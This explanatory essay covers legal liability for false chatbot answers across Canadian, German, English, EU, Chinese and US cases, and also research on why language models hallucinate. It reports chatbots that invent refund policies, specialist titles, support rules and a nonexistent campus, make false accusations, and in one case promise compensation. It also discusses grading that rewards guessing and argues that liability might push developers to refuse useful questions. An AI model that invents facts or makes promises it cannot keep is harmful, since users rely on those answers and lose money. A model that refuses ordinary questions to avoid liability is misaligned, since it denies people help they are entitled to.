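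The court granted an injunction, which did not require any patient to show that they had believed the chatbot or lost money. No patient received compensation. So far Aesthetify owes €260, interest and the costs of the case, and it risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. A patient who had paid for treatment because of the invented titles would have to bring a separate claim and prove fault and loss. The court gave Aesthetify leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

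DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to static web pages. There are only two decisions, and one could still be overturned, but they come from different legal systems and both conclude that a company cannot treat its own chatbot as a third party.

### Cursor's support bot

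Most disputes of this kind will never reach a judge. In April 2025, programmers who used the AI code editor Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed the company's support address and received a reply, signed "Sam", saying that each subscription covered only one device as a security feature. A bot had written the reply, and Cursor had no such rule. The programmer posted the reply on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

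Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly and explained that customers could use as many machines as they liked. The log-outs had come from a change meant to make sessions more secure. The company refunded the programmer and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

Customers are unlikely to sue over a $20-a-month subscription, so the threat of liability probably had little to do with Cursor's response. Its customers were programmers who talked to each other on the same forums, and it could have lost many of them within days. Moffatt, arguing alone with a large airline, waited about 15 months from the first refund request to the tribunal's decision.

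### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English judges have decided very few AI liability cases. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, tried to fill the gap with a Legal Statement of about 130 pages, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it. Its statements are not law, but English courts have followed earlier ones on cryptocurrency, according to *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), a notice from Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the drafters works.

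An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a company cannot be vicariously liable for it, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Someone who relied on a false answer must therefore show that a person or company made the statement, had it made on their behalf, or adopted it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises the view of the statement's drafters that a business may imply it has authorised the chatbot on its website, and that a court would then probably treat the chatbot's answers as the business's own. Lawyers call this "holding out", the same idea that underlies apparent authority.

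So far this agrees with *Moffatt*, but the drafters allow deployers two ways to avoid liability that Rivers did not. One is to label the output. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a provider that clearly presents answers as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to count as having made them, although the provider may still imply something about how well it has tested the tool. The law firm therefore advises companies to use disclaimers. Taken at face value, this would let an airline keep the savings from its chatbot and shift the losses back to its passengers by adding a disclaimer above the chat box. English courts can strike down unfair exclusion clauses, so the disclaimer might not always work.

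A company could also avoid liability if it had not been careless. The drafters would judge carelessness by the company's decisions about design, testing and deployment, not by the false answer itself. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and still produced one invented rule in 100,000 answers might therefore avoid liability, whereas Rivers would presumably have made it pay. A customer who signed a contract because of the answer would have an easier case, because the Misrepresentation Act 1967 would require the company to prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing what it said.

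The drafters see a weaker case for holding developers liable. They think a developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to people who use another company's chatbot. They also think the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because such a model has so many possible uses. Much depends on which uses count as unforeseeable. Customer service is among the most obvious uses of a language model, and an airline's lawyers would argue that any developer could have foreseen it.

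Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the drafters' conclusion that it is "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

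### New York's proposed ban on disclaimers

A New York bill would rule out the first of those ways to avoid liability. Clyde Vanel introduced it in the State Assembly as A222, now A222A, and Kristen Gonzalez introduced the same text in the Senate as S5668. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar the "proprietor" of a chatbot that stands in for a human representative from disclaiming liability for materially misleading or incorrect information that causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. The proprietor would have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, in type at least as large as the largest on the rest of the website, but that notice would not be enough to avoid liability.

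A proprietor would still avoid liability if it corrected the information and "substantially or completely cured the harm" within 30 days of being told. Moffatt emailed the screenshot of the chatbot's answer to Air Canada on 5 February 2023, so under such a rule the airline could have ended the matter by refunding the difference by 7 March. The $200 coupon it offered would hardly have been enough. The exemption is a sensible way to handle refunds because it gives companies a reason to settle small complaints without a tribunal, but it does nothing for customers who never complain, perhaps because they never learn that the chatbot invented the policy. The bill does not extend the exemption to bodily harm.

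The bill defines a proprietor as anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot, including government bodies, which the UK statement leaves out. It excludes "third-party developers that license their technology to a proprietor". An airline would therefore be liable for its chatbot, but the company that supplied the model would not, at least under this law. OpenAI would seem to be the proprietor of ChatGPT because it operates it, but lawyers could argue about whether ChatGPT stands in for anyone's human representative. The bill also makes proprietors responsible for keeping answers consistent with their formal policies, product details and terms of service, so its sponsors evidently had company chatbots in mind.

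The bill's ban on disclaiming liability does not by itself make anyone liable, and a company could argue that the customer must still prove carelessness under ordinary law. According to the New York State Assembly's *A00222 Summary*, the bill "imposes liability", which suggests that its sponsors meant it to go further.

The bill has not become law. The Senate version reached a third reading in March 2025 and went to the Rules Committee that June, but it returned to its original committee on 7 January 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*. BillTrack50's *NY A00222* shows the Assembly version back in committee on the same day. Unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends on 31 December 2026, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

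### When the assistant works for the user

The argument for deployer responsibility is harder to apply when the assistant acts for the user rather than for a company. Schneier and Sanders mention a plan by Visa and OpenAI for personal agents that make purchases for people, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. Under their rule, the answer depends on who deployed the agent. That could be the user, who sent it shopping, or the companies, which built it, run it and set its limits.

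An AI agent might book a $400 hotel room for a traveller after inventing a free-cancellation policy. The hotel never offered that policy and did nothing to suggest that the agent spoke for the hotel, so it can keep the money if the traveller cancels. The agent acted for the traveller, who is bound by the booking just as if a human assistant had made it. But a traveller whose human assistant mishandles a booking may have a claim against the agency that supplied the assistant. The rule that an agent's acts bind the person it acts for therefore settles the dispute with the hotel, but not who should ultimately bear the $400 loss.

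According to *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in Counsel, a magazine for English barristers, a provider that markets its chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" has arguably promised a service comparable to a human secretary's, so its duty to the user should extend to advice of that standard. A chatbot that made up a cancellation policy would fall short of that standard, because describing such policies accurately is a basic part of a secretary's job.

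Most of the reasons for holding a deployer responsible still apply to the supplier of such an agent, which designed it and makes money from it. But unlike Air Canada, which knew its own rules, the supplier doesn't know the hotel's cancellation rules and had no more say over them than the traveller did. Its terms may also put the responsibility on the user, as Microsoft's do for Copilot.

### "We cannot inspect the model"

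Companies that use someone else's model can object that they cannot examine the calculations behind an answer or retrain the model to prevent similar errors, and that the supplier may replace it with a version that behaves differently. Yet the courts treat the answer as the companies' own. A&O Shearman calls these companies the "squeezed middle" because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from the developer.

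A deployer can supervise a chatbot without being able to inspect its workings, much as an employer supervises a clerk without being able to read the clerk's mind. The employer gives the clerk instructions, restricts what the clerk may promise, and checks the work from time to time. The deployer can ask the chatbot the obvious questions before launch, have the software show the exact wording of the refund policy instead of a paraphrase, and pass anything unusual to a person. It can also decide that the chatbot is not good enough and leave it off the website. The customer can do none of this and did not choose the supplier.

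That answer works well for questions a company can predict, such as those about refunds, prices and qualifications, but it is less convincing for the rest. Aesthetify's filter was easy to add once the company knew which word to block, but it would not stop the chatbot from inventing a discount. The filter also blocks accurate answers. The company's website had advertised other doctors who really were specialists, and a chatbot that cannot use the word *Facharzt* cannot tell patients about them. For questions that nobody could have predicted, the deployer's responsibility has to rest on its decision to use the chatbot and take the savings, not on a failure to control it.

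The rule can also be hard on small firms. Tasmania Tours never asked its contractor to write about a hot spring. Under the Hamm court's reasoning, it would still be responsible for the page, and that would be hard to dispute, since visitors had nobody else to hold responsible for what the page said.

English law sometimes lets a deployer share its loss with the developer. The UK drafters give the example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, so it may have to compensate a patient for a fault in the tool even if it took every reasonable step. A&O Shearman explain that it could then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. But that statute only covers people who are themselves liable to the patient for the same damage. The drafters think the developer of a general-purpose model usually owes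 the patient nothing for uses it could not foresee. In that case, the trust cannot recover from the developer under the statute and must rely on its contract with the developer or on insurance.

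## The case for holding the developer responsible, with or without fault

Aesthetify could remove one word from its own chatbot's answers, but it had no influence over other chatbots running on the same model. Only the developer can change the model itself, and an improvement to the model reaches every business and user at once. The developer also decides how to train the model, how long to test it and when to release it, and it earns money from the businesses that use it. If a clinic is responsible because it chose a chatbot and profits from it, similar reasons apply to the developer. A general assistant such as ChatGPT usually has no separate deployer to hold responsible.

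Supporters of this view disagree about how far it goes. Some would make the developer pay whenever an invented option harms someone, however careful the developer was. Others would make it pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping tests that its competitors run. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day and, even though its developer has taken every reasonable precaution, one in 10,000 names something that doesn't exist. The developer would have to pay for any harm caused by those 100 or so answers a day under the first rule, but not under the second.

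One argument for dropping the fault requirement is that someone hurt by a false answer can hardly show what the developer did wrong, because they have no access to the training records or test results. Another is fairness, since a developer that releases a model knows that a few answers will do harm and keeps the income from all of them. The argument for keeping the requirement is that a company shouldn't have to pay for an error that no reasonable measure would have prevented. The strength of that argument depends on whether developers can make models guess less often, which experiments on training can help to answer.

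### Software as a product

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which lawyers call the Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

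Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but software counts as a new product once a company substantially modifies it. Developers replace their models so often that most assistants should soon come under the new directive. But the directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into their law.

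Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the customer's device or, like ChatGPT, on the company's servers. The legislators list AI systems as an example and treat developers as manufacturers. A free service is covered if the company offers it in the course of business. Open-source software that people share outside any commercial activity is not covered, but a company that builds it into its own product is liable for any defects it causes there.

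A business that puts its name on a chatbot also counts as a manufacturer. If it built the chatbot on a licensed model and the model was defective, an injured customer can claim the full amount from either the business or the developer. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from how the business designed the chatbot or from the business's instructions. This puts the customer in a much better position than English common law does. The UK taskforce thought that, under common law, the developer of a general-purpose model would seldom be liable for uses it could not foresee.

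The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect". The test concerns the public at large, so one user's hopes are irrelevant. Courts look at how the company presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it, including some careless uses. Warnings are part of the presentation, but they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. OpenAI's advice to check important information would therefore not decide a case. Its $100 cap on liability would not protect the company either, because a contract cannot limit this kind of liability towards the injured person.

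Even strict liability does not make a developer pay for every harmful fabrication. A developer could argue that the public has often heard that chatbots make mistakes, and that one invented mountain path does not make an assistant less safe than people are entitled to expect. An injured walker could reply that people may expect an assistant to get an occasional date wrong, but not to give directions to a path that never existed. Both arguments are reasonable, and courts will have to choose between them.

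The legislators made several points easier to prove. If the walker presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which would presumably include its test results. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The legislators give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

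Another presumption seems designed for cases about AI. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after the claimant has seen the developer's evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

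A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for invented options, since developers warn about them in their terms of service. The injured person's carelessness is a stronger defence, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation. For example, someone who walked past a barrier to reach the invented path might get nothing.

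### Lost money and false information

The directive compensates people for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. It also covers financial losses that follow from such damage, but not pure economic loss. A walker who breaks an ankle looking for a path that an assistant invented can therefore claim €3,000 for treatment and missed wages, but one who loses €3,000 on flights to an invented festival can claim nothing under the directive. An invented repair command that wipes a family's only copy of its photographs could lead to a claim, but the same command wiping work files on an office computer could not.

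Hardly any of the known losses from invented options would qualify under the directive, since most were purely economic. Soundslice and Stefanina's could not use it at all, because only natural persons can claim. People can still sue under national contract or negligence law, but without the directive's help with proof.

Another limit could exclude even the broken ankle. The European Union's legislators wrote in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a directive's purpose, that information is not "to be considered a product". Their examples are the content of media files and e-books, and the mere source code of software. Judges use recitals to interpret a directive, so a developer will argue that a chatbot's answer is information and that the people it harms must seek compensation elsewhere.

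### A horseradish remedy in a newspaper

The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case against the Austrian publisher KRONE-Verlag. On 31 December 2016, its newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* had printed a herbalist's column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly gave the time to leave the horseradish on the skin as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic reaction caused severe pain. She claimed €4,400 from the publisher.

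Austria's Supreme Court asked whether the newspaper was a defective product under the 1985 directive, and the Court of Justice ruled that it was not. The judges classed health advice as a service, while the directive covered only products. The printed newspaper was just the medium for the advice, and the mistake was unrelated to the paper's physical qualities. The publisher could still be liable under national law if it had been careless.

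Suppose a chatbot had recommended the horseradish and confused minutes with hours. In the newspaper, a person made the mistake, and the paper carried the words as it should. But no person would have written the chatbot's sentence. The program would have generated it while running, so the mistake would result from how the program works. The legislators recognised that software can cause damage "through its execution". The website KI-Codex similarly argues that an AI system's output is not itself a product but can be a symptom of defective software.

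Two of the legislators' examples support the reader who followed the chatbot. One is a navigation system that receives a continuous supply of traffic data. The legislators treat that supply as a component of the system, although it gives the driver only information. The other is a smoke alarm, whose only function is to warn people and which can be defective because it fails to do so.

The developer would reply that the reader is hurt the same way in both cases, by believing a recommendation and following it. The new directive still excludes services as such. It would also be strange if a health website escaped strict liability for a sentence written by its staff while a developer was strictly liable for the same sentence in a chat window. The reader's argument relies on the more natural reading of "execution", but a cautious court could easily use KRONE to reject it.

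The developer's argument is much weaker when an agent acts on something it made up. If the agent invents a command, runs it and deletes the user's photographs, the software itself has destroyed the data, without anyone reading or believing its output.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

The Munich case against Google concerned another kind of strict responsibility, a duty to stop making false statements. The claimants were GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, and its parent publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the shop's name. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It included claims that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions and changed names to avoid detection,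 and it linked them to unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about someone else.

The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they used its online form, and three weeks later it asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 28 May the regional court (LG München I, 2026) issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of them. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

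Google argued that it was only displaying what other people had published. Under a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, search engines have to act on a linked page only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to the overviews, which they regarded as Google's own statements. Google's AI had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. Above all, it had connected the publishers with certain companies, which none of the linked pages did. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue for that claim, because no other website had made it.

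The court also rejected Google's defence that users could open the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that a false statement does not become harmless just because further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read nothing else on the page. The judges added that an overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check it link by link.

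Google announced an appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026). In a statement published in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That claim is hard to reconcile with the court's finding about the invented connection.

The ruling helps users who follow bad advice less than it appears to. An injunction of this kind requires no fault, but the publishers would have to prove fault to get damages. They were also protecting their reputation, which German law treats as a right in itself. A traveller who has lost only money has no such right to rely on in an ordinary German negligence claim and would usually need a contract or a more specific law. Even a German restaurant in Stefanina's position might struggle, because an invented discount does not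 damage its reputation the way an accusation of fraud does.

The ruling also does not settle whether a company that only supplies models to others would be responsible, because Google had both developed and deployed the AI. LG München I attributed the answers to Google because it had chosen to offer the AI to its users and because nobody else could influence the algorithms. The first reason would also apply to a business that licenses a model for its website, while the second would apply mainly to the developer. The court did not have to decide whether either reason would be enough alone.

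### The invented campus in Hangzhou

In China, a man surnamed Liang sued the company that had both developed and deployed a general chat app over advice the app gave him. On 29 June 2025, he asked it about applying to a university. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the app described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. After he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

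The court rejected his claim. It made the ruling public at the end of December 2025, and newspapers reported it in January. It had not released the full judgment by February, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The fullest Chinese account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in the same province.

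Liang first argued that the company had to keep the promise of 100,000 yuan. The judges disagreed because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the app to announce an offer of compensation, and had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. Liang also could not reasonably have relied on a randomly generated promise, given ordinary business customs. This last reason explains why a court could reject Liang's claim and still side with Moffatt. Airlines do give refunds, and passengers expect to find the rules on an airline's website, but hardly anyone expects a free app to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer.

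The judges then considered strict liability, but they classed the app as a service under China's rules on generative AI and applied the ordinary requirement of fault. They reasoned that a general chat app has no specific purpose and that there is no practical quality standard an inspector could apply to it. They also thought that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, that the company can neither foresee nor fully control them, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. The EU directive treats the same sort of software as a product, but Liang would have recovered nothing under it either, because he claimed only financial losses.

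The court set out three duties of care to decide whether the company was at fault. The strictest applies to content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for 浙江法治报, thinks a provider is automatically at fault if its model generates such content. For ordinary errors, the provider must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific, timely warning when an important interest is at stake. It must also use technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate. According to CTILS, the court would demand more from services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship.

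The judges found it sufficient that the company had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching documents before answering.

They may have been lenient. Choosing a university is an important decision, and a general notice may not have been the timely warning their own test calls for. Liang's objection was also an obvious reason for the company's software to check the university's website before answering again. And a duty to do what competitors do is weak if every competitor does too little. In a 1932 American case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs had none, because a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

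Liang's claim would have failed in any case. He said he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money on checking the facts and the dispute, but he produced no evidence of a loss. The court also found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

### Walters v. OpenAI

An American judge gave even more weight to warnings. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it first replied that it could not open links, then produced a summary in which the group accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the summary was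 false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Riehl had not believed the summary, and she held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact either. He had seen OpenAI's general warnings and ChatGPT's message about the link, and he had a copy of the real complaint to compare with the summary.

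Cason also found no proof of negligence. Walters had not identified what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was careless in itself, because OpenAI knew it would sometimes produce false statements. Cason replied that holding OpenAI liable for the release alone would be liability without fault, which American defamation law does not allow in such a case. Walters's claim also failed because he admitted he had suffered no actual loss and had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

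Walters and the Munich publishers had similar complaints, but the courts reached opposite results, partly because the law differed and partly because the readers did. The Munich court did not need to find fault, and it had in mind anonymous people who might glance at an overview and move on. The Georgia case involved one reader, an experienced editor who had the original document. The court there considered OpenAI's warnings both in deciding what he could believe and as evidence that the company had been careful. A passenger who bought a ticket because ChatGPT invented a refund rule would have a stronger case than Walters in one respect, because the passenger would have suffered an actual loss. But OpenAI could point to the same warnings, and the passenger would still have to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken.

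US state attorneys general, some of whom sued OpenAI in 2026, have more resources to look for one.

### Would liability suppress useful services?

Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou court, defended the fault requirement in a comment printed with the report in 浙江法治报. Xiao wrote that strict liability at such an early stage could have a "chilling effect" and slow or even block innovation. Google's lawyers went further in Munich and suggested that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search.

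There is a serious economic argument against making the developer pay for every mistake. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about tenants' rights. Ninety-nine answers are correct and worth €20 each to the tenants who asked, and the one wrong answer costs a tenant €500. Together the tenants are €1,480 better off. But if the developer earns a cent per answer and has to pay for the mistake, it takes in €1 and pays out €500. It would do better to refuse such questions, and the tenants would lose a service that helped them overall.

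The EU's legislators took the opposite view of innovation. They wrote that clearer rules would encourage companies and consumers to take up new technologies, including AI, but the directive offers no evidence for this. LG München I noted that Google had also made its own prediction at the hearing without explaining or substantiating it, and that people can use a search engine perfectly well without the overviews.

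A stronger reply is that it depends on which losses the developer has to cover. The tenant's €500 is pure economic loss, so the EU directive would not make the developer cover it. Nobody has measured how often answers lead to physical injuries, but the sums for those may be manageable. If one answer in 10 million led to an injury costing €50,000, compensation would come to half a cent per answer, or €1.50 a month for someone who asks ten questions a day. At one in 100,000, it would come to €150 a month. Few people would pay that, but there would be little reason to protect an assistant that injured people so often.

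Developers also have options between letting an assistant answer freely and making it refuse. An assistant asked about a tenant's rights could quote the official page and link to it, or name an advice service after confirming that it exists. Liability would give developers a reason to build such features, even when they cost more than a standard warning.

Requiring fault avoids most of the chilling effect, since a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. But an outsider can rarely show what reasonable care would have involved, as Walters discovered. Legislators could keep the fault requirement and still make developers disclose their tests, known failures and rejected safeguards when someone has a plausible claim. The European Commission proposed something like this in 2022, in a separate AI Liability Directive meant to help people with fault-based claims under national law. Its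 disclosure rules covered only AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, which leaves out most chat assistants, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

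## Whether training could stop models from guessing

Under a fault rule, a developer pays only if it neglected a precaution that would have helped. One obvious precaution is to train the model to say "I don't know" when it has little basis for an answer. Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that models often guess instead because of how developers train and test them. They think developers could prevent much of this guessing.

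"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of the paper's lead author, Adam Kalai, and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. Pretraining on the large collection of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training uses graded answers to turn the base model into an assistant.

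### Why a model trained on true statements still produces false ones

Kalai and colleagues show why a model that had read only true statements would still write some false ones. They compare writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can also be used to judge validity by counting any statement above a certain probability as valid. If these judgments are often wrong, the model is giving too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones. Any probability the true statements lose goes to false ones, so the model will sometimes write them.

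To make this exact, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model writes something in E. For the judging test, half the statements come from the training text, all of it assumed to be true, and half are random picks from E. The model counts as calling a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of statements it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then

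err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score, so training would tend to reduce the gap.

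A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misjudges 20 percent of the statements and δ is 0.01, it must give wrong answers at least 38 percent of the time. Menu paths in an app resemble birthdays because there are many plausible wrong ones and few right ones. The formula gives no useful minimum for a plain yes-or-no question, where |V| is at least as large as |E|, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for those.

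### Facts that appear only once

The model is bound to misjudge statements about facts it has never seen if nothing else in its training text hints at them. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is of a species not yet recorded is roughly 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

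Their theorem puts this as a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is just under 19 percent. With only a million examples it falls below 8 percent, so the theorem gives a strong bound only for large collections of text.

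A base model could avoid guessing by writing "I don't know", but it imitates its training text, and people who write obituaries or help pages seldom mention what they don't know. The model therefore writes "I don't know" about as rarely as they do.

Many software settings presumably appear on only one help page, so the argument plausibly extends to them. However, the theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern, and product features do. A site that imports several kinds of tablature could well import another, so a guess about Soundslice is more likely to be right than a guess about a birthday, and more convincing when it is wrong. The formula therefore can't give a reliable percentage for product features.

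Some errors also have simpler causes. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, and weaker models make mistakes that better ones avoid. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the same company's R1, which reasons in steps before answering, correctly counted one.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think it fails to do so because developers compete on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, and most of these award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this grading, a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, though its grading guide might still rank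 "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details.

They propose to tell the model in the instructions that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1−t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point for t = 0.5, three for t = 0.75 and nine for t = 0.9. (They print two points for t = 0.75, but their own formula gives three.)

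Suppose a user asks where to find an export setting in an app, and the model is 30 percent sure that the app has one. Under ordinary grading, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should guess. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and abstaining is better because it still earns zero.

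The penalty can also reflect real losses if it is set to the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. In the earlier example of advice to tenants, a right answer was worth €20 and a wrong one cost €500, so the penalty would be 25 and the assistant should answer only if it is more than 96 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies so much between uses. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them.

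They also want the rule in the mainstream benchmarks, not in another specialised test for hallucination. A developer that did well on such a test by making its model more cautious would lose points on all the mainstream benchmarks.

This account of incentives is persuasive, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their rule to see whether it guessed less. Their best evidence that post-training matters is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after post-training. The base model's probabilities were evidently a useful guide to its reliability, and better post-training might preserve that information.

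### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that the cause lies deeper, in the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. A transformer represents each token through its relations to other tokens. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people's words also belong to a world where events happen in order and things have uses, while the model has only the relations between words. In their example, a prompt states that Aristotle learned from Galileo, who lived nearly 1,900 years later. A model may fluently explain how Galileo influenced Aristotle, since both names often occur near words about astronomy, even though it gives the right dates for both men when asked. They concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement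 to filters that leave the underlying flaw unchanged.

They write that the model has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain". The model does have to produce some token, but "I don't know" is also made of tokens, so it can abstain by writing that. Kalai and colleagues imagine a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate. It would not be a transformer, but nothing in a transformer's design prevents it from giving the same reply.

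The two sides mean different things when they call errors "inevitable". Kalai and colleagues apply the word only to base models that imitate their training text faithfully and have not seen every fact. By their formula, a model that makes no errors must imitate that text less closely, which post-training can bring about. Ackermann and Emanuilov mean that no transformer has the kind of contact with the world that would rule out false continuations, so errors will return in some form however the model is trained.

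The second claim is hard to test, because Ackermann and Emanuilov can count any improvement as another filter. It also has little bearing on liability, since a passenger who gets the right refund rule has no reason to care whether the developer fixed the flaw or masked it. The two sides largely agree on post-training, as Ackermann and Emanuilov also complain that it rewards polished answers and penalises hesitation.

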